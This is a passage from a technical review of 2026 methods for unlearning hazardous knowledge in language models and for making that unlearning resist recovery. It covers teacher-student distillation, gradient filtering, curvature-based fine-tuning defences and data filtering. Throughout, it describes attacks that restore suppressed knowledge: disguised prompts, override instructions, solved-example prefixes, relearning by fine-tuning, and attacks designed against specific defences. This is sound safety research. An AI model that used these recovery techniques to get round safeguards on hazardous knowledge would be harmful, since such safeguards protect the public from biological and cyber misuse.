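Three methods from 2026 keep ELM's basic arrangement but drop its expert prefix. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives a question along with an instruction to withhold a subject or to act as if it had never encountered that subject. The model being trained, called the student, receives only the question and learns to match the teacher. The three methods resist some prompt attacks, but their developers didn't test them against attacks that change the weights. Only DUET targeted hazardous knowledge. Another team fine-tuned a model trained with UNDIAL, a related method that uses no instruction, on hazardous biology, and UNDIAL held up poorly.

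### The plain prompted answer as a target

If x is the question and c the instruction, the target for a reply y is

P_target(y) = P(y | c, x)

ELM's target multiplies the original probability by the novice-to-expert ratio raised to the power of 500. The plain target is the prompted teacher's own output, which is text the model would actually write, so the student stays fluent without a separate fluency loss. But the student is only as ignorant as the instruction makes the teacher, because no ratio or exponent amplifies a weak effect.

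DUET matches the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. Writing g for a logit, *DUET* defines the loss for one question as

L = Σ H(g_student(k | x) − g_teacher(k | c, x)), summed over the teacher's K highest-scoring tokens k

H is the Huber loss, which squares small gaps but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme logits can't dominate it. The main setting is K = 1,000. The loss covers only the first token of the reply, on the assumption that this token largely determines the rest.

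The cut-off at K tokens prevents the extreme ratios that ELM's formula allows for nonsense tokens. It also means the loss does not directly affect any token outside the teacher's top 1,000.

Training takes very little data. For the Harry Potter novels, the forget set was 100 questions, or 1,319 tokens, with no answers. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it was 200 questions each. On Zephyr-7B, *DUET* reports these scores, in percent:

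| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 43.7 | 58.1 |
| DUET | 29.4 | 60.6 | 26.6 | 60.7 |
| RMU | 31.9 | 57.2 | 26.9 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 64.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 | 60.6 |

Each WMDP score comes from a sample of 500 questions, so DUET's lead over RMU could be due to chance. Before any attack, DUET's scores are about as good as ELM's on the same model, with no loss on MMLU.

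However, the instructions for these two subjects told the teacher to refuse, in one case questions about dangerous pathogens and in the other all questions about computer security. Only the Harry Potter instruction asked the model to answer as if it had never known the subject. So on hazardous knowledge, DUET trains a model to imitate refusal rather than ignorance. That model could score low and still have most of the knowledge, like the refusal-trained control that Łucki and colleagues attacked. DUET also trains only the first token of the reply, which is the one WMDP normally scores.

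With K = 1, the loss involves only the teacher's most likely first token. On 500 Harry Potter questions, this lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 40.0 to 5.7 (measured by ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100), about as far as K = 1,000, which lowered it to 6.1. A student can therefore reach a very low score by learning how to begin its reply, without any training signal about the answer itself.

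### Keeping the teacher's influence past the first words

Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, found a weakness in this kind of teacher. They gave a model a factual answer one token at a time, with and without an instruction to refuse, and measured how much the instruction changed the probability of each token:

Δ_t = log P(y_t | c, x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) − log P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

In their example, the instruction made the first token of the answer much less probable, but the effect soon faded. Given the start of a factual answer, the model tended to continue it despite the instruction.

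If the influence of ELM's prefixes fades in the same way, that would help explain why the method needs such a large exponent. The comparison is loose, because Pang and colleagues measured the influence of a refusal instruction on question-and-answer data and news articles.

They first strengthen a weak teacher by briefly fine-tuning it to keep refusing. They count a teacher as good if −Δ_t averages more than 1 both over the whole answer and over its second half, meaning the instruction cuts the probability of a typical token by a factor of at least 2.7. For one benchmark, fine-tuning on 20 invented examples was enough. In the experiment on news articles, half of the training examples included the first few words of the text to be withheld, so the teacher learned to refuse even after the text had begun.

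The student then writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies a target at every token. In the main experiments, training on the forget set minimises

L_forget = average over the student's answers of (1/T) × Σ_t KL(P_student(· | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ‖ P_teacher(· | c, x, y₁ … y_{t−1}))

where T is the length of the answer. ELM's erase loss uses fixed passages from the forget set, whereas this loss follows whatever the student currently writes, including any leaks. For the retain set, the same teacher works without the instruction.

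The order of the two distributions matters when the teacher has not been strengthened. The formula above weights each token by the student's own probability, so a student that almost never starts a refusal gets almost no training signal to start one. With an unstrengthened teacher, Pang and colleagues measured a forget-set ROUGE-L of 0.74 on Llama-2-7B (here on a scale of 0 to 1), compared with 0.99 before unlearning. Reversing the order lowered it to 0.04. With a strengthened teacher, both orders gave 0.003.

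They also trained on only the first token, as DUET does, using an unstrengthened teacher. The score on Llama-2-7B fell only to 0.92, or to 0.45 with the order reversed. This model had learned to recite the answers almost word for word, which may make it harder to deflect with a single token than a model with ordinary knowledge of Harry Potter.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUSE*, apply a similar method to models that read images as well as text. The aim is for a model to stop identifying a person while still being able to describe the person's clothes. CUSE replaces the face or name in the input and checks which tokens of the reply become less probable. These tokens get a higher weight w_t in the forgetting loss:

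L = Σ_t w_t × KL(P_teacher(· | c_f, x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ‖ P_student(· | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})) + λ × (the same loss on the retain set, unweighted and with an instruction to answer fully)

The forgetting term averages over tokens and over the student's own replies. When Ding and colleagues used fixed replies instead, accuracy on the forgotten profiles fell only from 59.2% to 57.0%, compared with a fall to 11.2% with the student's own replies. This is a good reason to train on the student's replies, but the result measures how well the method suppresses answers initially, not whether the suppression lasts.

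### What prompts still draw out

Telling a model trained with DUET to ignore earlier instructions had little effect, but disguising the questions had more. *DUET* rewrote 100 Harry Potter questions as requests for academic research or fan fiction, asked each one ten times, and used a language model to judge whether the replies revealed the answer. The attack succeeded 35.6% of the time against DUET, compared with 38% to 44% against three other unlearning methods. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so we can't say how much of the lost knowledge these requests brought back.

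DUET did better when the test changed from answering questions to continuing a passage. A student trained only on questions scored 7.1 on Harry Potter passages, compared with 26.5 for the original Llama-3.2-3B, so the suppression isn't tied to the question format. The suppression was weaker on other models, where ROUGE-L on the 500 questions fell only by about half, from 50.4 to 24.6 on Mistral-7B and from 31.9 to 16.7 on Qwen2.5-3B.

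Small drops in ROUGE-L are also poor evidence of forgetting, because the student's score fell from 40.0 to 27.6 when the teacher was told only to give shorter answers.

Pang and colleagues tested LEAF-OPD against adversarial questions about real celebrities, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the RWKU benchmark. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the reply:

| | Fill in the blank | Plain question | Adversarial question |
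|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| After LEAF-OPD | 13.1 | 5.9 | 29.2 |
| Share of score left | 15% | 8% | 39% |

No other method in the comparison did better on the adversarial questions. Still, these questions drew out about five times as much knowledge as plain ones did, so a low score on plain questions overstates how much the model has forgotten.

CUSE appears the most robust of the three. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was tested on a benchmark of fictional people, its multiple-choice accuracy on the forgotten profiles was 11.2% with ordinary prompts and between 10.4% and 12.8% with irrelevant prefixes, paraphrases, jailbreaks or repeated sampling. But these attacks were mild; the irrelevant prefixes, for example, were single neutral phrases, much shorter than the filler that broke ELM. Ding and colleagues also tested CUSE on copyrighted characters, but not on hazardous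 knowledge.

None of these prompt attacks used WMDP. The original DUET paper does not test its hazardous-knowledge models with the long filler or solved biology questions that worked against ELM. Those models were trained on only 200 short questions per subject, so their suppression could easily depend on the form of the input.

### UNDIAL after solved examples and fine-tuning

UNDIAL lowers the original model's logits for the tokens to be forgotten and trains the student to match the result. This acts on the answer more directly than a refusal does. UNDIAL was less effective than DUET on Harry Potter, where it lowered the score on the 500 questions from 40.0 to 29.1.

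Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, included UNDIAL in a comparison that did target hazardous biology. They first placed solved WMDP questions before the real one. The examples and the test questions came from separate halves of the benchmark. The table gives a score from 0 to 1 for producing the correct answer:

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.549 |
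| Llama-3.1-8B, UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 0.102 | 0.163 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, UNDIAL | 0.055 | 0.101 | 0.223 |

Five examples removed almost all of the effect of UNDIAL unlearning on Llama, and ten did on Qwen. The examples didn't contain the answers, so the models must still have stored them. ELM held up better against solved WMDP questions, though the scoring and base models differ.

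For the fine-tuning attack, Sondej and colleagues trained the unlearned Llama model for ten passes through hazardous statements, then tested it on 95 questions about other facts. This closely follows Deeb and Roger's split-facts test. They measured what share of the words in the correct answer appeared in the model's output, and kept the attacker's best result. UNDIAL scored 25.7%, RMU 27.9% and NPO 25.2%, compared with 28.3% for a model given the same attack without any unlearning.

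Most of the knowledge had probably never been removed, so fine-tuning did not have to restore it. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted slightly from the original model's, so that all methods did similar damage. Under that limit, UNDIAL lowered the average probability of a correct answer only from 16.0% to 14.0% before any attack. The limit is strict, and UNDIAL can suppress much more when allowed to do more damage. But even when they loosened the limit thirtyfold, every older method they compared ended above 11.0% after the attack, while the original model ended at 16.8%.

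Sondej and colleagues were promoting their own method, RepSelect, but they tuned UNDIAL over 30 trials to resist this attack as well as possible. They also tested whether quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, would undo unlearning, but they didn't include UNDIAL in that test or in their fine-tuning attacks with harmless text.

### Comparison with a model that never learned the subject

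LEAF-OPD's results on TOFU are the closest thing to evidence of removal. On TOFU, researchers can train a reference model that never sees the fictional authors the other model is meant to forget.

The reference version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.41 on questions about the forgotten authors, since a guess such as "She was born in Lisbon" shares many words with the right answer. The LEAF-OPD version scored 0.003 because it learned to imitate a teacher instructed to give a fixed refusal, which shares almost no words with the right answer. Its near-zero score therefore suggests that it behaves very differently from a model that doesn't know the answer.

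Another TOFU measure looks past the refusal, at how a model divides its probability between correct and incorrect answers. A statistical test then asks whether the unlearned model and the reference differ. A p-value near 1 means that the test found no difference, and one below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence of a difference. Pang and colleagues report these values for LEAF-OPD:

| Model | Authors forgotten | p-value |
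|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.097 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 0.014 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

Only the Qwen value is consistent with the two models being alike, but it comes from 40 questions, too few to detect a moderate difference. The values in the last two rows are much smaller partly because those tests used more questions, 200 and 400. They still rule out the claim that LEAF-OPD made Llama-2-7B match the ignorant reference model. They don't prove that the facts survived, because training could also have pushed the probabilities past those of an ignorant model.

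A more informative test would be to fine-tune both models on the same data and compare how quickly they relearn the facts. Neither *DUET* nor Pang and colleagues report such a test, or any test with quantisation or probes. Lee and colleagues' student relearned quickly even after matching a truly ignorant teacher, and the teachers here still have the knowledge, so their students may well relearn quickly too. The newer methods' better scores are therefore evidence of more fluent and sometimes stronger suppression, but no result so far shows that any of them removed hazardous knowledge.

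## What has made recovery harder, and at what cost?

Several defences from 2026 make unlearned knowledge much harder to restore by fine-tuning. Their side effects range from a loss of a few points in general ability to a model that nobody can usefully fine-tune. SpecDef is the only one whose developers tested it on an ELM model. It makes further training fail rather than removing knowledge.

### Making fine-tuning break the model

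The largest learning rate η that is safe for fine-tuning depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as a weight changes. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½hw², where h is the curvature and the best value of w is zero. The slope is hw, so each step gives

new w = w − η × hw = (1 − ηh) × w

Each training step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, so the weight approaches zero only if η is below 2 ÷ h. At η = 3 ÷ h, the multiplier is −2 and the error doubles in size at every step. In a network with billions of weights, the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. If a developer raises the curvature in a few directions, an attacker has to choose between a rate that breaks the model and one so low that the rest of the network hardly learns.

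Rosati and colleagues prove that the loss's largest curvature is at least a weight matrix's largest singular value times factors from the rest of the network. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in particular directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α, then adds a layer after each one to shrink the result by the same factor, so the model's outputs stay almost the same.

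If the matrices were single numbers, SpecDef might replace a weight of 2 with a weight of 20,000 followed by one of 0.0001. An input of 1 would still give an output of 2. But changing the second new weight by 0.00001 changes the output by 0.2, which is 20,000 times as much as the same change to the original weight would have. Common optimizers move every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a rate that used to be safe now ruins the output.

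Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of the ELM model, then repeated the fine-tuning attack that had quickly undone ELM. As before, a run ended when the model reached 60% on WMDP biology, when its perplexity doubled, or after 510 steps. The table shows the average number of steps and final score for three of the five learning rates.

| Multiplier α | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
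|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 steps, 61.6% | 26 steps, 63.7% | 33 steps, 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 176 steps, 42.4% | 20 steps, 26.7% | 10 steps, 21.8% |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, 20.4% | 10 steps, 21.6% | 10 steps, 19.0% |

With a multiplier of 10,000, every run at all five rates broke the model almost at once, while its average score was still below guessing level. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks by no more than one point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

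Rosati and colleagues count a broken model as a success for the defence. This is reasonable if every setting breaks the model, but otherwise an attacker can return to the original download and try another setting. A model whose perplexity has doubled may also still be useful. When Rosati and colleagues switched to the Muon optimizer, the average score at a multiplier of 10,000 rose to between 41% and 50% by the end of the runs, most of which ended because perplexity had doubled. A multiplier of 100,000 kept the score between 33% and 40%.

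Developers would have to choose the multiplier carefully, because one that is too small can speed up fine-tuning. The right value also depends on the attack. A multiplier of 10,000 protected the ELM model against the standard optimizer, but it didn't reliably stop training that removed refusals from Llama-3.1-8B.

SpecDef's main drawback is that it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. It would prevent hazardous knowledge from returning by accident, but only because customers couldn't train the model for anything else either. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a determined attacker can undo SpecDef, and a broad class of defences that slow training, using resources that grow linearly with the model's size. They therefore consider such defences useful against accidents and unskilled attackers, but not secure against well-resourced ones.

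SpecDef does not stop prompts from recovering the knowledge. It leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged, so Hindi filler should restore as much of the ELM model's score as it does without SpecDef.

### Editing the minor components

A defence can also allow fine-tuning but make its own edits where an attack is slow to reverse them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looked for such places in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. On forget-set text, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, with the rest spread across a long tail of minor components.

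Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed less and recovered more slowly. A simplified, linear model of training predicts this. If σ² is the variance along a component and T is the number of attack steps, then

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where c is a constant. Suppose an attack has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack would have reversed only about 3%, and it would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%.

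The method, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the dominant part of each activation h before calculating the unlearning loss:

h′ = h − Σ (h · v_k) v_k

The vectors v_k are the average activation, scaled to length 1, and the leading principal components. The loss then acts mainly on what remains.

The study tested this with Deeb and Roger's split-facts attack, training the model on four fifths of the unlearned facts and testing it on the rest. The table shows WMDP biology scores, which are the average probability the model gives to the correct answer letter. "MLP Breaking" makes the outputs of feed-forward layers unlike their original values. CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang, removes common directions from the unlearning gradient.

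| Method | Before the attack | After the attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + minor components | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

The full combination ended at 26.4%, close to guessing, while RMU ended at 49.8%. CIR accounts for most of the gap. MLP Breaking with CIR ended at 29.7% without the minor-components step, and adding that step to RMU alone lowered the final score by only about a point. The full combination lowered MMLU by less than a point.

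The extra benefit from minor components is plausible but small. In biology, removing middle-ranked or random directions gave final scores of 29.3% and 29.7%, no better than CIR without the extra step. The biology set had 144 questions, so the held-out fifth had about 29, too few to distinguish methods that differ by three points. On cybersecurity questions, the minor-components step lowered the final score from 37.2% to 31.6%, but replacing it with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to tolerate small changes to its weights, lowered the score further, to 28.5%.

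The study also includes an attack designed to defeat its own method. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. This raised the biology score from 23.9% to 28.0% against the full combination and from 35.1% to 64.7% against gradient ascent. The full combination held up well, but nobody with a reason to break it has attacked it yet.

### RepSelect

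Sondej and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis by looking at changes to the weights. The gradient for one weight matrix is a sum over tokens t:

G = Σ g_t a_tᵀ

Here a_t is the activation entering the matrix, and g_t measures how changing the matrix's output would affect the loss. They found that the directions in which activations vary most on hazardous text also matter on harmless text. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions accounted for 36% of the variation on ordinary biology text. The leading directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", and weaker ones to particular strains and techniques.

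Editing the shared directions damages ordinary abilities, and fine-tuning on similar text soon restores them. Sondej and colleagues measured what share of each weight change, within all the directions they analysed, fell in the top 50. The share was 34% for a simulated attack and 33% to 41% for older unlearning methods, but only about 6% for RepSelect.

RepSelect starts by training a temporary adapter on the forget set, to bring out knowledge or behaviour that the model might not otherwise express. It then collects the gradient over one pass through the forget set and weakens its leading directions. If λ_i is the singular value for direction i and λ_min is the smallest among the top 512, RepSelect multiplies the part along direction i by

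λ_min ÷ λ_i

A direction whose singular value is 100 times λ_min keeps 1% of its strength. RepSelect filters both the incoming and outgoing sides of the gradient, applies a single update to the weights and discards the adapter. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

In the fine-tuning comparison that UNDIAL had done poorly in, RepSelect did far better than any other method. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the tokens of correct answers on 95 biology questions:

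| Attack | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless biology | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

RepSelect's resistance to harmless biology text is especially important because, in Łucki and colleagues' tests, such text restored most of what RMU and refusal training had suppressed. RepSelect achieved this while lowering MMLU by only 0.2 points. Letting it disturb the model more reduced the probability after the attack to 0.5%, but lowered MMLU by about 22 points.

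After the fine-tuning attack, the unlearned model's freely written answers contained 16.9% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 28.3% without unlearning. This drop is smaller than the one in probability. The comparison doesn't include a model that never learned the facts, so we can't tell how many of those words such a model would have produced.

Sondej and colleagues also tried two attacks designed against RepSelect. One filtered its training updates in the same way as RepSelect, and the other trained only in the weaker directions. Both recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. This makes sense if the weaker directions mostly hold details of individual facts, because training on some facts would then do little to recover the others.

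Placing solved WMDP questions before the real one had no effect on RepSelect either. Its score stayed at 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.517 for the original Llama model given five examples. Sondej and colleagues describe this score both as multiple-choice accuracy and as the probability of the answer's tokens. If it is accuracy, 0.001 is far below what guessing would give, and the model may have stopped answering in the requested form. They didn't test irrelevant filler, which affected ELM much more than solved WMDP questions did.

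RepSelect and the minor-components method also had an easier task than ELM. Their forget sets contained three sentences restating the fact behind each question, including those later used for testing. ELM has to suppress a whole subject using a sample of research papers. The new methods' results are good evidence that unlearning can durably remove facts a developer lists, but it is still unclear whether these methods can remove hazardous facts the developer didn't list.

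### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, the method designed to resist tampering, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights so that those attacks fail. Of the methods that Che and colleagues tested, only TAR withstood the attacks, but the resulting model was of little use, with a chat rating of 1.2 out of 10.

Li, Tao and colleagues note that TAR checks whether the model keeps its abilities before the simulated attack, but not whether it can still learn afterwards, so a model that had become bad at learning anything could pass.

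Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning, rehearses an attack on a copy of the unlearned model and records the resulting change in the weights, Δ. It adds the same Δ to the model being defended, θ, and to a frozen reference, θ₀, then minimises

L = L_forget(θ + Δ) + λ × KL(reference θ₀ + Δ ‖ defended model θ + Δ)

The first term keeps the forgotten answers suppressed after the attack. The second, calculated on retain-set text, keeps the defended model close to a reference model given the same training. Harmless changes from that training appear in both models, so the loss doesn't penalise them. The developer then chooses among saved versions by checking how well each learns a new task.

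Li, Tao and colleagues applied this defence to a three-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned information about fictional authors with Gradient Difference. After the attacker retrained the model on a tenth of the forget set, its answers scored 25.0 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 45.4 without the defence. Its accuracy after learning to classify news articles was 85.2%, compared with 82.0% without the defence. When the reference didn't receive Δ, the overlap was about as low, at 23.9, but news accuracy fell to 78.9%, which shows that low relearning can hide a reduced ability to learn.

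The protection depends on the original unlearning method. With RMU, the defence only lowered the overlap after the same attack from 88.0 to 52.3. On facts about real people, the model trained with Gradient Difference and the defence ended at 11.1%, well below guessing, so it was probably still avoiding correct answers. Li, Tao and colleagues also report less recovery for RMU on WMDP, but they leave attacks designed against their defence to future work.

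### Flattening the path back

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that high curvature alone doesn't guarantee slow fine-tuning. If the loss on harmful data slopes steeply near the released weights, an attacker can still make quick progress. Their method, BECON, therefore also creates a plateau, where a small step hardly lowers that loss. For a step of length ρ in the steepest direction, the improvement is roughly

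L(θ) − L(θ after the step) ≈ ρ × length of the gradient

BECON's training loss penalizes this improvement and includes terms that make the curvature more uneven. Unlike SpecDef, BECON targets the loss on harmful data, so customers can still fine-tune the model for other purposes.

On Zephyr-7B, three passes of fine-tuning on the biology forget set raised an NPO model's WMDP score from 26% to 51%, while a model trained with both NPO and BECON stayed at 26%. In a second test, with 60 forget-set samples, the NPO model reached 63%, regaining nearly all of its lost score, while the model trained with both reached 36%, regaining about a quarter.

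These were short attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues ran longer ones only against a safety-trained Llama-2-7B model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests it complied with after different numbers of passes through harmful training data:

| Defence | 5 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
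| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |

All three defences had nearly the same result. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. It also lowered scores on two general benchmarks, ARC from 76.3% to 71.7% and HellaSwag from 59.0% to 55.3%, though MMLU barely changed. The researchers varied the length and learning rate of the attacks but report none designed specifically to defeat BECON.

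### Never teaching the subject

Removing hazardous documents before training leaves far less knowledge for an attack to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The models showed no loss of unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what existing post-training defences could withstand.

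Rosati and colleagues got a filtered model past 60% on WMDP biology much sooner, but they trained it on the benchmark's questions and answers, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on documents.

Filtering the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The larger drawback is that a developer has to decide what to filter before training begins. If the model already exists, the developer has to train a new one. Distillation into a fresh network has largely the same drawback.

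Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A filtered model that knows no virology may still be able to summarise a virology paper or answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, the approach behind Representation Rerouting, helped against this because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

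### Which defences could protect ELM

The table shows how far each defence's evidence applies to ELM and whether it has faced an attack built with the defence in mind.

| Defence | Combined with ELM | Attack designed against it |
|---|---|---|
| SpecDef | Yes | Yes, and it succeeds |
| Minor components | No | One, by its developers, with little recovery |
| RepSelect | No | Two, by its developers, both weaker than ordinary fine-tuning |
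| TAR | No | Rosati and colleagues report one that defeats earlier defences |
| Update-Matched Unlearning | No | None reported |
| BECON | No | None reported |
| Data filtering | No | Supplying the information in the prompt |

Some of the untested combinations would be easy to try. Update-Matched Unlearning works with any method whose forget loss a developer can calculate after a simulated attack, and ELM's erase loss can be calculated this way. BECON adds penalties to an existing unlearning loss, which could be ELM's. The minor-components method fits ELM less well because it changes losses calculated from activations, while ELM's losses depend only on output probabilities.

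RepSelect's filter is perhaps the most promising, because it acts on gradients, which ELM's erase loss also produces. The developer would probably have to update whole weight matrices instead of training ELM's small adapters, and Gandikota and colleagues found that updating whole matrices severely damaged general ability. Filtering out the shared directions might prevent that damage, but if ELM's effect depends on those directions, the filter would also remove much of what lowers the model's score.
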